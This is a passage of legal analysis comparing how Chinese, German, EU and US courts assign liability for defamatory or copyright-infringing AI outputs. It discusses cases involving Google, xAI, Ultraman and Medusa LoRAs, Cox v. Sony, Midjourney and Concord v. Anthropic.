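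Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, has a claim that avoids most of Walters's problems. It sued Google in March 2025 because an AI search summary stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company over its sales practices. The attorney general had sued other solar businesses, not Wolf River. The company alleges that customers cancelled contracts, which would show that readers believed the summary and that the company lost money. As a private business, it would probably need to prove only negligence. Google said it corrected the error quickly after learning of it.

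The Wolf River case had not reached trial by the end of 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025) described blame for false AI statements as a central question in emerging litigation. Chen Kun, a law professor at Nanjing University, praised the Nanjing court in Legal Daily for avoiding the large awards he associates with foreign courts. That contrast is doubtful for AI defamation, because Li at least got an apology and Walters received nothing.

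### German rulings on Grok and search summaries

German courts have been more willing to treat generated statements as the company's own, partly because German law lets a person obtain an order against a false and damaging statement without proving fault. A claim for damages normally does require fault.

In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued an interim injunction against xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok. Grok's account on the social network X had falsely stated that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money. The court held xAI responsible for the statement. Grok had published it under its own account, so xAI could hardly claim to be hosting someone else's post. The interim order does not finally decide the dispute.

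In 2026 the Munich Regional Court reached a similar result for search summaries. *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results* reports that Google's AI Overview had falsely connected two German publishers with fraud, and that the court found Google could be liable. According to a post on Google's developer forum, *The German Court Ruling That Proves Google Is Responsible*, the court regarded the summaries as Google's own statements rather than search results. The Nanjing court drew almost the same distinction. The Munich court is a court of first instance, and its rulings can be appealed to the city's Higher Regional Court.

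These rulings go further than the German Federal Court of Justice's 2013 ruling on Google's automatic search suggestions. That court held that Google could be responsible for suggestions that damaged a person's reputation, but normally only if Google failed to check them after a complaint. The Nanjing court was more lenient towards suggestions and did not hold Baidu liable for them, even though Li had complained.

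The law elsewhere in the EU is less settled. The Digital Services Act protects companies that host other people's content until they know it is illegal. According to Cheng, European scholars disagree about whether this protection can cover generative AI. Some would include chatbots that work like search engines, while others would exclude them because the model itself supplies the content. The second view fits the German rulings better. People can also complain to data-protection authorities about false personal data.

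### Disclaimers, notice and knowledge

In the United States, a disclaimer can defeat a claim if it shows that readers would not have taken the statement as fact. A disclaimer helped OpenAI against Walters, but one would help Google much less if Wolf River proves that customers believed the summary. The developer's prior knowledge is decisive in claims by public figures, who can rarely prove actual malice unless they complained first. A private claimant who never complained can still win if it proves negligence.

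Notice has a more formal role in China. A provider that receives a proper complaint about an invented crime must act, even if it displays a general warning on the screen. Without a complaint, the claimant must show that the provider knew of an obvious infringement or failed to take a reasonable precaution. The Nanjing ruling makes this easier to show for AI answers on a public search page than for a private chat. A higher court could still narrow the ruling, particularly if Baidu obtains a retrial.

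In Germany, if the court treats the answer as the company's own statement, none of the three is necessary for an injunction. A disclaimer could matter if it changed what readers understood, but a small notice under a confident accusation of fraud probably wouldn't. A claimant who wants damages still has to prove fault, and a complaint that the company ignored would be good evidence of it.

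## Chinese copyright rulings on preventing infringing outputs

Owners of cartoon characters face much the same problem as people defamed by chatbots, because a model can draw a character for anyone who asks and there may be no stored picture to delete. Courts in Guangzhou, Hangzhou and Shanghai have each ruled on a service that produced pictures of someone else's character. The Guangzhou court held its defendant liable as an infringer, the Hangzhou court held its defendant liable for helping users infringe, and the Shanghai court cleared its defendant.

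Three of a copyright owner's rights are at issue here: copying a work (reproduction), turning it into a new work (adaptation) and making it available to the public online. To prove copying, the owner normally has to show that the defendant had access to the work and that the result is substantially similar to the work's original expression.

A company that does one of these things itself without permission is a direct infringer. A Chinese court can order the company to stop even if it was careful, but it generally owes damages only if it was at fault. A company that helps or induces someone else to infringe is a contributory infringer, and is liable only if it was at fault.

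### The Guangzhou Ultraman case

The company with the exclusive Chinese licence for Ultraman, a superhero from a Japanese television franchise, sued the operator of a website that offered AI conversation and picture generation. The published judgment calls the website "Tab". The operator bought access to the AI model from another company and connected it to the site through a programming interface. It had not trained the model.

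*China's First Case on AIGC Output Infringement*, by the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, reports that the site responded to the prompt "Ultraman" with a picture identical to the original character. Asking for Ultraman with long hair produced the same figure with long hair, and asking for a cartoon style produced a cartoon version.

The Guangzhou Internet Court ruled on 8 February 2024. It presumed that the operator had access to Ultraman, because the character is famous in China and the programmes are on major streaming sites. It held that the pictures closest to the original design infringed the reproduction right, and that others, which kept part of the design and added new features, infringed the adaptation right. Because it had found both infringements, the court saw no need to decide whether the operator had also made the works available online.

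The presumption of access is harder to justify for the operator, which may never have handled an Ultraman picture, than for the model's developer, which the licensee had not sued. The operator argued that it should not be responsible for another company's model. The court rejected this argument because the Interim Measures' definition of a service provider includes anyone who offers generative AI through a programming interface.

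Jiang and Wu (2024), in *The world's first case involving a generative artificial intelligence*, criticise the court for not first asking whether the generated pictures were works that copyright could protect. This matters because adaptation in Chinese law means creating a new original work, and a generated picture of the character with long hair may not be a new work if it has no human author. The Shanghai court later took that view.

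### What the operator had to block

The operator had already filtered some keywords, but related words still produced pictures of Ultraman during the trial. The court ordered the operator to take further measures so that no Ultraman-related prompt would produce a picture substantially similar to the originals.

Keyword filters have the same weaknesses here as in defamation cases. A user can get around a filter by naming one of the many individual Ultramen or by describing a silver and red giant with a glowing light on his chest. Blocking all such descriptions would also block requests for an original robot.

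A second method is to check each picture after the model generates it and before the user sees it. Software can compare the picture with reference images of Ultraman and withhold close matches. This can catch pictures of Ultraman produced by disguised prompts, but the operator has to decide how similar a picture must be before it is withheld. A low threshold will block other silver superheroes, while a high one may let through an Ultraman seen from behind.

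The order is demanding because it requires a result, whereas the Hangzhou court in Liang's case required only proper effort to make answers accurate. The difference is justifiable because an order to stop comes after a court has found infringement and concerns one known character. But no filter is perfect, so a court enforcing the order would have to distinguish gaps that ordinary users find from those that take an expert an afternoon to find.

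The licensee also wanted the operator to delete Ultraman from its training data. The court refused because the operator had not trained the model. An operator in this position cannot alter what the model has learned, but it can filter prompts, check generated pictures, press its supplier for a fix or change suppliers.

### Three duties from administrative rules

The operator's fault mattered to whether it owed compensation, which the court set at 10,000 yuan. The court found that it had failed to take reasonable care in three ways:

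- It had no complaint channel on its site, even by the date of the trial. Article 15 of the Interim Measures requires one.
- It had not warned users, in its terms or elsewhere, against infringing other people's intellectual property. The court derived this duty from Article 4 and reasoned that users may not understand the risk.
- It had not labelled its pictures as AI-generated. Article 12 requires labels, as do separate rules of 2022 on deep synthesis, a Chinese regulatory term for technology that generates or alters content.

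None of these three precautions would have stopped the model from drawing Ultraman. A better filter would have been most likely to do so, and the court dealt with filtering when it ordered the operator to stop the infringement. An operator that had taken all three precautions could still have been a direct infringer and received the same order, though it would have had a better argument against paying damages.

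Bird & Bird's *Liability of AI Service Providers for Copyright Infringement* (2024) quotes the court's warning against putting "excessive obligations" on service providers. A small site could meet the three duties within a week by writing a warning, adding a label and opening a complaints address, whereas reliably recognizing every famous character would be a large project.

### The Hangzhou LoRA case

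The same licensee sued a second company 12 days after the Guangzhou ruling. CMS's *Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development Co. Ltd. v Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology* names both parties. Shanghai YaoWang Law Offices' *Landmark Ruling On AI-Generated Content And Copyright Infringement In China* (2025) translates the platform's name as Tentacle AI.

Users of this platform could make and share LoRAs, small add-on files that adapt an image model to a particular style or character. A model stores what it has learned in large tables of numbers. If one table, W, has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, ordinary further training could change all million numbers in it. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves W unchanged and trains two smaller tables, B (1,000 rows by 8 columns) and A (8 rows by 1,000 columns). Multiplying B by A gives a table of corrections the same size as W, and the software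 uses W + BA in place of W. Training therefore sets 16,000 numbers instead of a million, so the file is small enough to share and a hobbyist can make one from a few dozen pictures.

A user made an Ultraman LoRA by uploading pictures of Ultraman, choosing a base model, adjusting some settings and starting the training. The user could then publish the LoRA with a cover picture and samples. Other people could add it to a base model and generate pictures of Ultraman by typing a prompt, without uploading anything.

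The Hangzhou Internet Court ruled on 25 September 2024 that the platform was not a direct infringer. The licensee had relied on the right to make works available online, and users had uploaded, trained and published the material. There was no evidence that the platform had supplied infringing content itself. The court held it liable for contributory infringement because it should have known what its users were doing and had not taken the necessary measures. According to Hogan Lovells, the court relied on five main factors:

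- **The type of service.** The platform was a commercial business that adapted open-source models to particular uses, so it should have understood what people used it for.
- **How obvious the infringement was.** Ultraman is famous, and the platform displayed Ultraman pictures on its homepage under "Recommendations" and "IP Works".
- **How reliably the LoRA worked.** Output from an ordinary image model is hard to predict, but adding an Ultraman LoRA produced his distinctive features again and again.
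- **How the platform made money.** It sold memberships and points, and rewarded users for publishing models and inviting friends.
- **What it had done about infringement.** Its user agreement said it would not review uploads, and there was no clear evidence of a prominent complaint channel. It blocked some content and began intellectual property checks only after the licensee sued.

The file's place on the homepage is the most persuasive of these factors. A platform that hosts a million files can plausibly say it missed one, but not one on its own homepage. The LoRA's reliability is the most useful factor for later cases, because it counters the usual argument that nobody can predict what a model will draw. The profit factor adds less, since nearly every commercial platform charges users or rewards them for being active.

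The court ordered the platform to delete the infringing pictures and LoRAs, stop offering those LoRAs and pay 30,000 yuan. It refused to order the platform to delete everything connected with Ultraman, because users may lawfully study or enjoy pictures they keep private. It also said that training can sometimes be fair use.

On 30 December 2024 the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the judgment, but its ruling supports the five factors less strongly than this suggests. Only the licensee appealed, mainly over unfair competition, and the court declined to comment on fair use, according to *给AI模型训练商的中国法合规清单* (2026) by Cai Jing and Qiu Jiexin, lawyers at Jincheng Tongda.

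The platform introduced checks after it was sued, and the trial court took these as evidence that it could have acted earlier. The appeal court saw them as a sign of a constructive attitude, which helped to defeat the claim of unfair competition. Both conclusions are reasonable, because a company can be careless at first and still run an honest business. The appeal court also found that the platform had not designed its training service for copying Ultraman. By contrast, the writing tool in the later Hangzhou case was designed to produce fake recommendation posts.

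### The Medusa case

Medusa is one of the main female characters in *Battle Through the Heavens*, an animated series based on a Chinese fantasy novel. A user surnamed Li took more than twenty screenshots of her, used them to train two LoRAs with an AI platform's "Train LoRA" function, and published and sold the LoRAs. Other users could then generate images of Medusa from a prompt. The copyright owner sued Li and the platform.

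On 3 November 2025 the Jinshan District People's Court in Shanghai held Li liable for infringing the reproduction right and the right to make works available online. He had to pay 50,000 yuan, including the owner's costs. The court did not find that he had infringed the adaptation right, reasoning that the LoRA and its pictures were not works because he had contributed too little creative effort. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the Guangzhou ruling, but it made little difference to Li, since he had infringed the other two rights.

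The court cleared the platform. According to a 21st Century Business Herald report reproduced in OECD's *Shanghai Court Rules User Liable for AI-Generated Copyright Infringement* (2025), the platform had a complaint channel and checked models before publication. After it received the court papers, it promptly removed all the Medusa models, updated the keywords in its review system and told an overseas platform about the problem.

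The Shanghai Intellectual Property Court upheld the result on 29 April 2026. In Cai and Qiu's account, the court gave three reasons for clearing the platform. The platform had provided a technical service and had not itself copied or spread the character. The infringement was not obvious to someone paying ordinary attention, because comparing the pictures with the original took considerable judgement. And the platform had taken the necessary precautions before and after it learned of the problem.

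The appeal court also explained when Li had infringed the reproduction right. It held that training a LoRA on a picture does not in itself reproduce the picture. The LoRA file contains a statistical compression of the training pictures, and copying is complete only when the model generates something substantially similar.

This reasoning is open to question because a JPEG file is also compressed data that means nothing without software, yet it is undoubtedly a copy. The court's answer is that a trained model, unlike a JPEG, does not necessarily reproduce a picture from its training. That answer is convincing for a general model trained on millions of pictures, but less so for a LoRA made from twenty screenshots to draw one character every time.

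### Why the Shanghai platform escaped liability

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Intellectual Property 2026*, a guide for practitioners, that a court cleared a platform because it had a complaint mechanism and intellectual property clauses in its user agreement. They are describing the Jinshan judgment in the Medusa case, which was not public when they wrote. Their summary leaves out the platform's review before publication and its prompt removal, so it makes the defence sound easier than it was. The appeal court later added that the infringement was hard to spot.

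| | Guangzhou | Hangzhou | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the character came from | A model trained by another company | Pictures uploaded by users | Screenshots uploaded by one user |
| How visible it was | Famous character, named in the prompt | Famous character, shown on the homepage | Character that the court thought hard to identify |
| Precautions | Some keyword filtering, but no complaint channel, warning or labels | No review of uploads and no prominent complaint channel until after the suit | Complaint channel, user terms and review before publication |
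| Platform's liability | Direct infringement | Contributory infringement | None |

The Hangzhou and Shanghai platforms offered similar functions and both acted after the owner sued, so timing alone does not explain the different results. The Shanghai platform already had working precautions and had not promoted the infringing files. MLex's *China's AI copyright rulings diverge on platform fault, align on liability baseline* (2025) describes the difference as one between neutral service providers and more active participants.

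How famous the character was also mattered. Zhao Chenxi and Ruan Kaixin of East China University of Political Science and Law argue in *如何认定AI模型生成平台的著作权侵权责任* (2026) that only certain animation fans would know this Medusa. The name could also refer to the figure in Greek myth, a song or a plant.

That is the weakest part of the case for the platform. The 21st Century Business Herald reports that the novel was the first on its website to pass 100 million clicks and that the animation topped Tencent Video's paid chart in the first half of 2025. The platform had a section for animation, so it should have known more about popular series than an ordinary person. The name was ambiguous, but a moderator who looked at sample pictures of the character would have had much less doubt. The result is still defensible because a moderator who recognises a character still doesn't know whether the user has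 a licence, and the platform removed the models once the owner objected.

Ma, Xu and Wu (2026) think that courts in the three regions agree on when AI platforms are liable (*Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*). In their view, a platform does not infringe directly when users upload the material, write the prompts and publish the results. It has no duty to review prompts or training pictures in advance, but it is liable if it knew or should have known of an infringement and failed to take reasonable care.

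This describes the Hangzhou and Shanghai rulings well, but not the Guangzhou one. The person using Tab typed a few words and uploaded nothing, so Ultraman's appearance must have come from the model. The rulings are easier to reconcile if the source of the character decides which rule applies. A service resembles a host when it lets people share their own LoRAs, but it supplies the picture itself when its model can already draw Ultraman.

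### Whether breaking an administrative rule proves fault

The Guangzhou court moved quickly from finding a breach of the Interim Measures to finding fault. There are good reasons to allow this, since the rules were public, applied to the operator, and set out its duties in advance, so a judge who relies on them does not have to invent a standard afterwards.

Xiong Qi (2025), a law professor at Huazhong University of Science and Technology, objects in *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任* that such rules cannot be a direct basis for copyright liability. The rules implement public laws such as the Cybersecurity Law, which protect national security and the public interest. They are also inconsistent about these companies' role, the point that matters most in copyright. Article 22 of the Interim Measures calls the companies service providers, while Article 9 makes them responsible as producers of online content.

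Xiong is right that a regulator's label should not decide whether a company infringed copyright. But a rule can be evidence of what a careful company does without being the basis of the claim. The judge should then ask what harm the rule was meant to prevent and whether following it would have made a difference.

Tab's lack of a complaint channel contributed little to the harm. The licensee discovered the pictures in late December 2023 and sued in early January 2024, so with a complaint form, the operator might have blocked the character a week or two earlier. The missing channel would have contributed much more if an owner had spent six months trying to reach someone at the company while users generated 50,000 pictures.

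Jiang and Wu note that the court's focus on the duty of care moved the burden of proof on causation to the operator. This helped the licensee, which could not know what other users had generated. The shift is fair if the operator has records of those outputs and can use them to show that its breach made no difference.

US law draws similar distinctions. In many states, breaking a safety statute is negligence in itself if the statute was meant to protect people like the claimant from the kind of harm that occurred. Breaching an administrative regulation is often only evidence of negligence.

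Breaking the rules hurts a company's case more than following them helps it. The Medusa platform's complaint channel clearly helped it, but neither Shanghai court treated compliance with the Interim Measures as enough. A platform with a complaint form, a clear warning and a label on every picture would meet all three of the Guangzhou duties. If it also put an Ultraman LoRA at the top of its homepage, it would probably still be liable on the Hangzhou court's reasoning, because it should have noticed a famous character in its own recommendations.

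Under Article 3 of the 2026 Opinions, judges should likewise consider what was technically possible as well as what the rules required. US courts also generally treat compliance with a regulation as evidence of care, not as a complete defence.

### What a missing label proves

Labelling is the clearest test of how far a regulatory breach should count in a copyright case, because adding an "AI-generated" label to a picture of Ultraman discloses where the picture came from without changing what it shows.

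The Guangzhou court thought that labels protect copyright owners as well as the public's right to know. This is partly right, since a label makes it harder to pass off a generated picture as official artwork, and a hidden marker can help an owner find out which service produced it. But neither prevents the copying, so a missing label should count for little when a court decides whether an operator took care to avoid infringing outputs.

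A missing label should count for much more if the harm comes from deception. Suppose a site generates a realistic poster for an Ultraman exhibition that does not exist, and 200 fans pay a fraudster for tickets. A visible label might have warned many of them. Its absence would then be good evidence of fault if the fans sued the site, though the site could argue that the fraudster would have cropped the label out.

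The Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content of September 2025 are more detailed than the Interim Measures. The visible label must suit the medium, for example text on a picture or a spoken notice in audio. The hidden label goes in the file's data and must include the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. If a user asks, a provider may supply a file without the visible label, but it must first make the user's own labelling duty clear in the user agreement and then keep a record for at least six months. The measures also prohibit maliciously removing or forging labels.

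A provider that follows this procedure has evidence that it acted properly, even if the user later publishes the picture without a label. The records could also help a copyright owner identify the user. Hidden labels are less reliable because a screenshot usually doesn't copy the original file's metadata.

Regulators enforce these duties even when no one sues. The law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the cyberspace authorities cracked down on false information spread without AI labels. A fine or warning in such a campaign would show a breach, but a claimant would still have to link that breach to the harm.

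Article 50 of the EU AI Act divides the duties differently. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that machines can read and detect, as far as technically feasible. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, which the Act defines as generated or altered content that resembles real people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic.

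A cartoon of Ultraman would rarely meet that definition, so a site like Tab would need machine-readable marks in the EU but often no visible label. The Guangzhou court gave three reasons for finding the operator at fault, and one was the lack of a visible label on similar drawings. A company that uses the same picture service in both markets could therefore comply with the EU rules and still be at fault in China.

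The Act's preamble also says that complying with the transparency duties does not indicate that the use of a system or its output is lawful. A labelled copy can therefore still infringe copyright. Chinese courts have not said this so directly, but it follows from their view that labelling is only one of several precautions.

### The dispute over treating generators as hosts

Judges and scholars disagree about whether an AI company should have the protection that Chinese law gives to websites carrying other people's content. Xiong makes the fullest argument that it should, and bases it on how people use a generator:

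- The provider does not choose the content or store it in advance. The user asks for something, and the model produces it.
- The provider cannot decide which elements will appear, since the same prompt may give different pictures.
- The provider gives the picture only to the person who asked. If the public sees it, that is because the user published it.

Xiong concludes that courts should apply the existing rules for hosting and search services to generative AI by analogy. Like a generative AI service, a search engine responds to whatever people type and cannot check every result beforehand. He thinks writing new rules while the technology is changing so quickly would risk conflict with the old ones and overburden small companies.

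He would treat a provider as knowing of an infringement if it steers users towards infringing prompts, for example by suggesting them. If it only responds to what users type, a court should expect no more of it than its ability to manage information allows. He would not require it to alter the model in advance, and would require a change afterwards only when there is evidence that a particular prompt consistently produces infringing content.

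Practice in Shanghai is close to this position. According to Shanghai Observer's *AI侵权怎么判？* (2026), Tang Ruoyu, a judge at the Jinshan court, told a press conference in November 2026 that the notice rule applies to AI platforms. Zhao Chenxi and Ruan would apply both the notice rule and the red-flag rule to AI platforms, which they see as not significantly different from older online services.

Others put more weight on what the company does. The lawyer Cheng Nian told the 21st Century Business Herald that a platform may become a content provider if it opens a section for a particular character or designs its service to lead users towards one. The same report quotes Sha Li, a judge in the Hangzhou case, who thinks platforms owe a higher duty of care because LoRAs are easy to make and other people can reuse them repeatedly. Cheng Xiao argues, in the context of defamation, that a model's output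 is the company's own act. Applied to copyright, that argument would remove the analogy with hosting altogether.

The analogy works for shared LoRAs, because a user makes the file, the platform stores it, and a copyright owner who complains can identify what to remove. It works less well for a picture generated from a short prompt. A search engine links to a page that someone else published, so the copyright owner can sue that publisher, whereas the owner of a work copied in a generated picture may have nobody to sue except the generator's provider.

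A student who generates one picture of Ultraman and keeps it as phone wallpaper has probably not infringed copyright, because Chinese law allows people to use published works for their own study or enjoyment. If the provider can be liable only for contributing to a user's infringement, it is not liable here, because the user has not infringed. The same would be true if 100,000 people did this, although the copyright owner might lose sales of licensed wallpaper. The Guangzhou court avoided this result by treating the provider as the one who copied.

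Xiong's test of consistent results is useful even if one rejects the analogy with hosting. Suppose a copyright owner runs the prompt "Ultraman" 100 times and gets the character 95 times. The provider can reproduce that test, block the prompt and check whether the fix works. If a description of a silver robot produces something like Ultraman once in 5,000 attempts, the provider would find it much harder to reproduce the result or check a fix, and a filter strict enough to stop it would block many non-infringing pictures. Xiong does not say how often the character must appear, so judges would have to set the threshold.

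He also proposes that, after a complaint, the provider label the disputed content as possibly infringing and give users an effective way to object. The label is a poor substitute for blocking when the prompt plainly produces a copy, because the provider would go on supplying infringing pictures. It is more useful in doubtful cases such as parody. The right to object would reduce the risk of overblocking, which also arises with false complaints about defamation. For example, an artist would have some way to get their own silver robot restored if a filter blocked it.

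## US and European copyright rulings on infringing outputs

American and European courts face the same dispute over whether an AI company copies a work itself or only helps its users copy it. In the United States, the answer largely determines whether the company's precautions matter. European courts have been quicker to treat the output as the company's own, and EU officials have begun to describe the precautions they expect.

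### Direct and contributory infringement in the United States

Under US law, a person or company directly infringes copyright by copying, adapting, distributing or publicly displaying a protected work without permission or a defence such as fair use, even if they weren't careless. A company whose model draws Spider-Man despite good filters can still be liable, though its efforts may reduce the damages.

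However, the defendant must have made the copy itself. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), a federal appeals court in New York considered a cable company that let customers record programmes on its central servers. The court held that the customer made the recording, because the customer chose the programme and pressed the button.

An AI company can argue that its users, like the cable customers, make the copies themselves. The argument is weak for a short prompt, because a cable customer got exactly the programme they had picked, whereas someone who types "Spider-Man" gives only a name and the model adds the mask, costume and pose. It is stronger if the user uploads a picture of Spider-Man and asks for a different background.

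If the user made the copy, the copyright owner can still sue the company for its role, claiming contributory infringement or vicarious liability. Vicarious liability applies to a company that could have stopped the infringement and profited directly from it, even if it didn't know about it.

Until 2026, many courts held a company contributorily liable if it knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it. In *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007), a federal appeals court in California applied this rule to online services. A service could be liable if it knew specific infringing material was available through its system and failed to take simple measures to stop further harm. This test is close to China's notice and red-flag rules.

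### *Cox v. Sony*

The US Supreme Court rejected liability based on knowledge alone in a case against Cox Communications, an internet service provider. Sony and other music companies had sued Cox over songs its subscribers pirated. Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026) reports that the music companies relied on more than 163,000 infringement notices from a monitoring firm. They argued that Cox kept repeat infringers online for their subscription fees while disconnecting customers who did not pay. A jury awarded them $1 billion. An appeals court ordered damages recalculated but upheld the finding of contributory infringement.

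On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Cox. Under its test, quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*, a provider is liable for a user's infringement "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement". To prove intent, the copyright owner must show that the provider either induced the infringement or sold a service tailored to infringement. Cox had done neither, since people use internet access for many lawful purposes. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that liability cannot rest only on "knowledge of infringement and insufficient action to prevent it", according to IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Reverses $1 Billion Verdict, Rules Cox Not Contributorily Liable* (2026).

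All nine justices agreed on the result but not on the test. AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026) explains that Justice Sonia Sotomayor would have kept material contribution and other forms of secondary liability. Her opinion does not bind lower courts.

A company's knowing failure to act can still be evidence of intent. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court held that two file-sharing companies could be liable for inducing infringement. They had tried to attract former users of Napster, a service notorious for piracy. The Court treated their failure to develop filters as further evidence of intent, but said that this failure alone would not have been enough. An AI company that advertises with film characters and refuses to filter them is therefore more exposed to an inducement claim than one that only refuses to filter.

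*Cox* also gives companies less reason to respond to complaints. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act protects hosts that respond from liability, but a company that would not be liable anyway has less need for that protection.

The Hangzhou platform that hosted the Ultraman LoRA would have had a better defence under *Cox*, since a company is no longer liable in the US just because it should have known about an infringement. An Ultraman LoRA is arguably tailored to infringement, but the platform as a whole had many lawful uses. The copyright owner's best argument would be that the platform encouraged infringement by recommending Ultraman files on its homepage.

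However, *Cox* may help AI companies less than it appears to, because Cox only carried data between its subscribers and the rest of the internet. An image generator produces the picture itself, so a copyright owner can allege direct infringement, which doesn't depend on the company's intentions.

### The studios' suits against Midjourney and MiniMax

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, an American company that generates images and video, in June 2025, and Warner Bros. sued it that September. The studios allege that subscribers can get characters such as Darth Vader and the Minions by asking for them. They argue that Midjourney could block these requests because it already blocks violence and nudity. Naraghi's *Major Studios Strike Back* reports their allegation that Midjourney responded to their demands by releasing a new version that made the infringement worse. The studios want the court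 to halt the service until it has proper copyright protections.

The comparison with violence and nudity shows that Midjourney can filter prompts and pictures, but it doesn't show that copyright filtering is equally easy. Unlike a nudity filter, a copyright filter needs a list of characters and their owners. The studios could supply this for their own films, but a freelance illustrator might struggle to provide it.

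Midjourney now relies on *Cox*. Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026) reports that Midjourney asked for judgment on the contributory claim in July, arguing that there was no evidence it had displayed copyrighted material or encouraged users to produce it. The studios opposed the motion in August, arguing that their complaints contained many allegations of intent and that Midjourney had ignored their vicarious liability claim, according to MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026). The judge had not ruled by then.

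Vicarious liability suits the facts well because Midjourney runs the model and can refuse any prompt. It is harder to prove that Midjourney profits from the infringement. The appeals court in *Cox* rejected vicarious liability because subscribers paid the same monthly fee whether or not they pirated music. Midjourney also charges for subscriptions, so the studios would need evidence that people subscribe partly to make pictures of famous characters.

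The parties have also disputed how to measure how often Midjourney produces infringing images. The studios tested the service with their own prompts and put the infringing results in their complaint. Midjourney asked to see the prompts that had failed to produce such results. *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (2026) describes the ruling of 15 June that refused this request. Failed prompts matter because a service that produces 20 copies in 25 attempts probably has no working safeguard, while one that produces 20 in 50,000 probably has a fairly good one. But Midjourney can run its own tests, so it can still prove how often its model draws characters such as Darth Vader. Shumaker's *AI Copyright Showdown* reports that the court did allow limited disclosure about technological safeguards.

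The same three studios sued MiniMax, a Chinese company whose service, Hailuo AI, generates images and video. On 22 May 2026, two months after *Cox*, Judge Stanley Blumenfeld Jr. refused to dismiss the case. He held that the court had jurisdiction over both defendants, one in Shanghai and one in Singapore, and that the studios had plausibly alleged infringement in both the training and the outputs. Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) quotes him as calling the outputs "near perfect likenesses" of the characters. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Blumenfeld Jr. rejects motions to dismiss* (2026) notes that his opinion reproduced an alleged example showing R2-D2 and C-3PO from *Star Wars*.

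The contributory claim against MiniMax is stronger than the one against Midjourney because of how MiniMax allegedly promoted Hailuo. According to Offit Kurman, a US law firm, the studios allege that MiniMax used generated clips of their characters in its advertising and sponsored tutorials on making videos such as "Spider-Man and Supergirl kissing in the park". If the studios can prove this, it would be much closer to the inducement that *Cox* requires than a failure to filter would be. The judge had to assume at this stage that the allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish that MiniMax infringed anything.

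*Cox* therefore makes marketing more important than filtering for a company that wants to avoid contributory liability. Such a company should keep famous characters out of its advertisements, suggested prompts and tutorials. None of this protects the company if a court decides that it made the copies itself.

### The claims against OpenAI and Microsoft

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other newspapers brought similar cases. They alleged that ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot could reproduce long passages from their articles. OpenAI objected that the *Times* had needed contrived prompts to get these results.

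In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein, in New York, let the contributory claims proceed. He found it plausible that the companies knew or had reason to know that users were infringing, partly because the *Times* had supplied more than 100 pages of examples. That was enough under the law at the time but would not be under *Cox*, because the examples show what the companies may have known, not what they intended. A general chatbot also has too many lawful uses to look like a service tailored to copying newspapers.

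The newspapers' direct claims do not depend on *Cox*. In October 2025 Judge Stein allowed a group of authors to pursue a direct claim over outputs, including a detailed ChatGPT summary of George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones*. He thought a jury could find the summary substantially similar to the book. A filter that blocks only word-for-word passages would not have caught the summary.

### The guardrails agreement in *Concord v. Anthropic*

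The most detailed American example of output safeguards is in an agreement rather than a ruling. Concord, Universal and other music publishers sued Anthropic in 2023, alleging that its chatbot Claude reproduced their song lyrics. They asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. At the hearing, Judge Eumi Lee strongly recommended that the parties settle the part about outputs, which they did in December 2024, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Parties agree to stipulation Anthropic maintains "already implemented Guardrails"* (2024).

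Anthropic agreed to keep its existing guardrails, which check what users type and what Claude generates, and to apply similar ones to future models. It may change how the guardrails work as long as the changes do not make them materially less effective.

The agreement also lets the publishers notify Anthropic when the guardrails fail to block lyrics, and Anthropic must investigate promptly and work with them in good faith. Music Business Worldwide's *Universal Music, Concord Music, ABKCO welcome court-approved guardrails in Anthropic AI dispute* reports that Anthropic must also explain in writing when and how it will fix the problem, or state clearly that it will not.

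This resembles the notice rule, except that Anthropic has to run its guardrails before anyone complains and may refuse to act on a complaint if it answers in writing. The publishers could then take the refusal back to Judge Lee, who kept the authority to resolve any dispute. The written answer would also give them better evidence of what the company knew and chose to do than most copyright owners get.

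The agreement is weak evidence of what the law requires, because Anthropic admitted no liability and promised to continue what it was already doing. It also suits publishers that have a known catalogue of songs and lawyers to monitor the results, but gives no protection to a songwriter with two songs and no lawyer.

Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) reports that Judge Lee denied the part of the injunction motion that concerned training. She also initially dismissed the claims about users' infringement because the publishers had not adequately alleged that Anthropic knew or had reason to know of any. The publishers amended their complaint, and in October 2025 she let the claims proceed on the basis that Anthropic knowingly allowed Claude to output lyrics and benefited financially, as Loeb & Loeb reported later that year. After *Cox*, the financial benefit helps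 the publishers more than the knowledge does, because it supports vicarious liability.

### *GEMA v. OpenAI*

The leading European case also concerned song lyrics. GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, sued two OpenAI companies over nine well-known German songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's *Männer*. With web search turned off, ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in response to simple requests. On 11 November 2025 the Regional Court of Munich I ruled largely for GEMA.

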